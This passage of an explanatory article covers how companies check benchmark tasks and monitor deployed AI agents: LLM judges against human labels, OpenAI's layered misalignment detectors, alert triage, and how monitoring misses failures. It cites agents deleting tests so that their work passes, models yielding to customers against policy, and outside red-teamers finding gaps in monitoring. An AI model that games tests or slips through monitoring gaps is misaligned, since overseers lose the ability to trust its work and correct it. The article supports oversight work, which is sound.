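The third is to write a rubric and compare its labels with people's. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that the 13 models they tested completed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that the more capable models failed more often than the weaker ones. Either pattern suggests a faulty task, and the researchers used both to develop the rubric. They next gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the task was to blame. They then checked every task by hand.

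They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The table compares these results with those of the two judges and of a separate manual check by a team at Amazon.

| Checker | Faulty tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged |
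|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Amazon's team | 20 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

The judges missed very few faulty tasks but wrongly flagged many sound ones. This hardly mattered here, since people can check 35 flags by hand and half of the tasks were faulty. With the same error rates, about 9% of GPT-5's flags would be right in a benchmark where only one task in 20 was faulty.

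The reference labels aren't certain either, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks after the judges had produced their first set of labels, so anchoring may have made the judges look better than they were. The rubric also excluded successful runs, so this search couldn't find tasks that agents passed when they should have failed.

The fourth principle is to measure how the labels relate to the outcomes, starting with how common the behaviour is in successful and failed runs. On average, the models solved 20.8% of all 50 tasks in all five attempts, but 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. They almost never solved the faulty tasks reliably, so the original score understated their reliability by about half. Kirgis and colleagues warn against inferring causes from such comparisons without an experiment. Runs in which the discount agent changes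 a setting might lead to more complaints only because they involve more complicated shops.

They then searched the stored transcripts again, this time for cases where the agent gave in to a customer. On 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Neither model had to rerun the tasks, because the evidence was already in the transcripts.

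### Who reads the alerts?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers between the company's agents and its human reviewers. The first consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent looks further, and the final layer is an automated investigation, after which people respond. In the earlier system described in March, the human reviewers came from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident response teams.

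Such layers can save people a lot of time. Suppose the discount team adds a second automated check that dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the correct alerts. The 239 daily alerts would shrink to 58, of which 38 would be correct. The team could then read all of them with its 60 readings and find 38 deleted tests a day, up from 10. For deleted tests, the second check could compare the test files before and after the run. Adding a second check is a better way to find more deletions than giving up random reading.

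The second check would also dismiss most of the accidental alerts about the changed setting. As the layers get better at confirming known failures, people see less of everything else, and reading a random sample of unflagged runs becomes more important. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits could serve the same purpose as the discount team's random readings if they include runs that no layer flagged.

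A simulated attack is most informative if the company follows it through to a human decision. The discount team's detector flags 40 of each day's 50 deletions, but without the second check people open only a quarter of the alerts and see about 10 of the deletions. The detector's sensitivity is therefore 80%, but the whole pipeline's is only 20%. The second check raises the pipeline's sensitivity to 76%. A company that reports only how often its detector flags a planted failure may greatly overstate how often anyone would act on a real one.

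### Where the loop can break

Neither the detector nor the random readings can find a failure in a run that the company never recorded. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. As a simple precaution, a company can compare the number of transcripts with a separate count, such as the number of runs it billed to customers. If the totals differ, some runs are probably bypassing the log.

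Alerts can also pile up. A team that reads 60 of 239 alerts a day leaves 179 unread. If it works through them in the order they arrived, then on day 30 it will be opening alerts from day 8, and the customer will have had a broken shop for three weeks. The team would do better to choose from each day's new alerts. It should find more deletions by opening the most suspicious ones first, but choosing at random also lets it estimate the total. If 10 of 60 randomly chosen alerts are correct, about 40 of the 239 probably are.

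An outdated rubric is harder to notice because the failures it misses can make the agent seem to have improved. Suppose a new model inside the agent deletes tests in a way that the detector recognises only half as often. The number of daily alerts falls from 239 to 219, which could easily be chance. The readers find five or six deletions a day instead of 10, and may conclude that the agent is deleting tests less often.

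Replacing the model inside the LLM judge can cause the same problem, and Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole detector again afterwards. The team can use its stored, labelled transcripts for this. If the agent's own model changes, the team has to label new runs instead, because the stored transcripts show how the old agent failed.

Privacy rules limit what people can read and how long the company can keep transcripts. If the discount agent's largest customers don't allow anyone to read their code, a failure that occurs only in large shops may never appear in the random readings. If the company kept transcripts for only 7 days, its search for changed settings would find about 280 cases, compared with 1,200 over 30 days.

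Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details from the transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. This makes reading more acceptable, but it can conflict with their second principle, because removing file names or code may also remove evidence of a failure. For a known pattern, a fixed rule that reports only whether the agent changed a certain setting might be an acceptable substitute, since no person has to see the customer's code. Such a rule can't replace open reading, which depends on a person seeing the details.

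A reader's hunch is easily lost if nobody has the job of following it up. Nobody acted on the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The hunch about goblins was quickly checked with a count, but the problem went unfixed for months. A hunch therefore needs a quick test and a person with the authority to act on the result.

Dubois and colleagues recommend keeping notes of odd behaviour and where it occurred. If the discount team's readers share such notes, they could search a single day's runs after first seeing the changed setting, on about day 8, rather than wait until they have seen it three times, which would take 24 days on average. Searching with an LLM judge would cost about $1,000 and should find around 40 more cases, so a reader who opened 20 of the alerts would probably find three or four of those cases. If the developer then fixed the problem promptly, the team would spare about 800 customers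 an untested fix.
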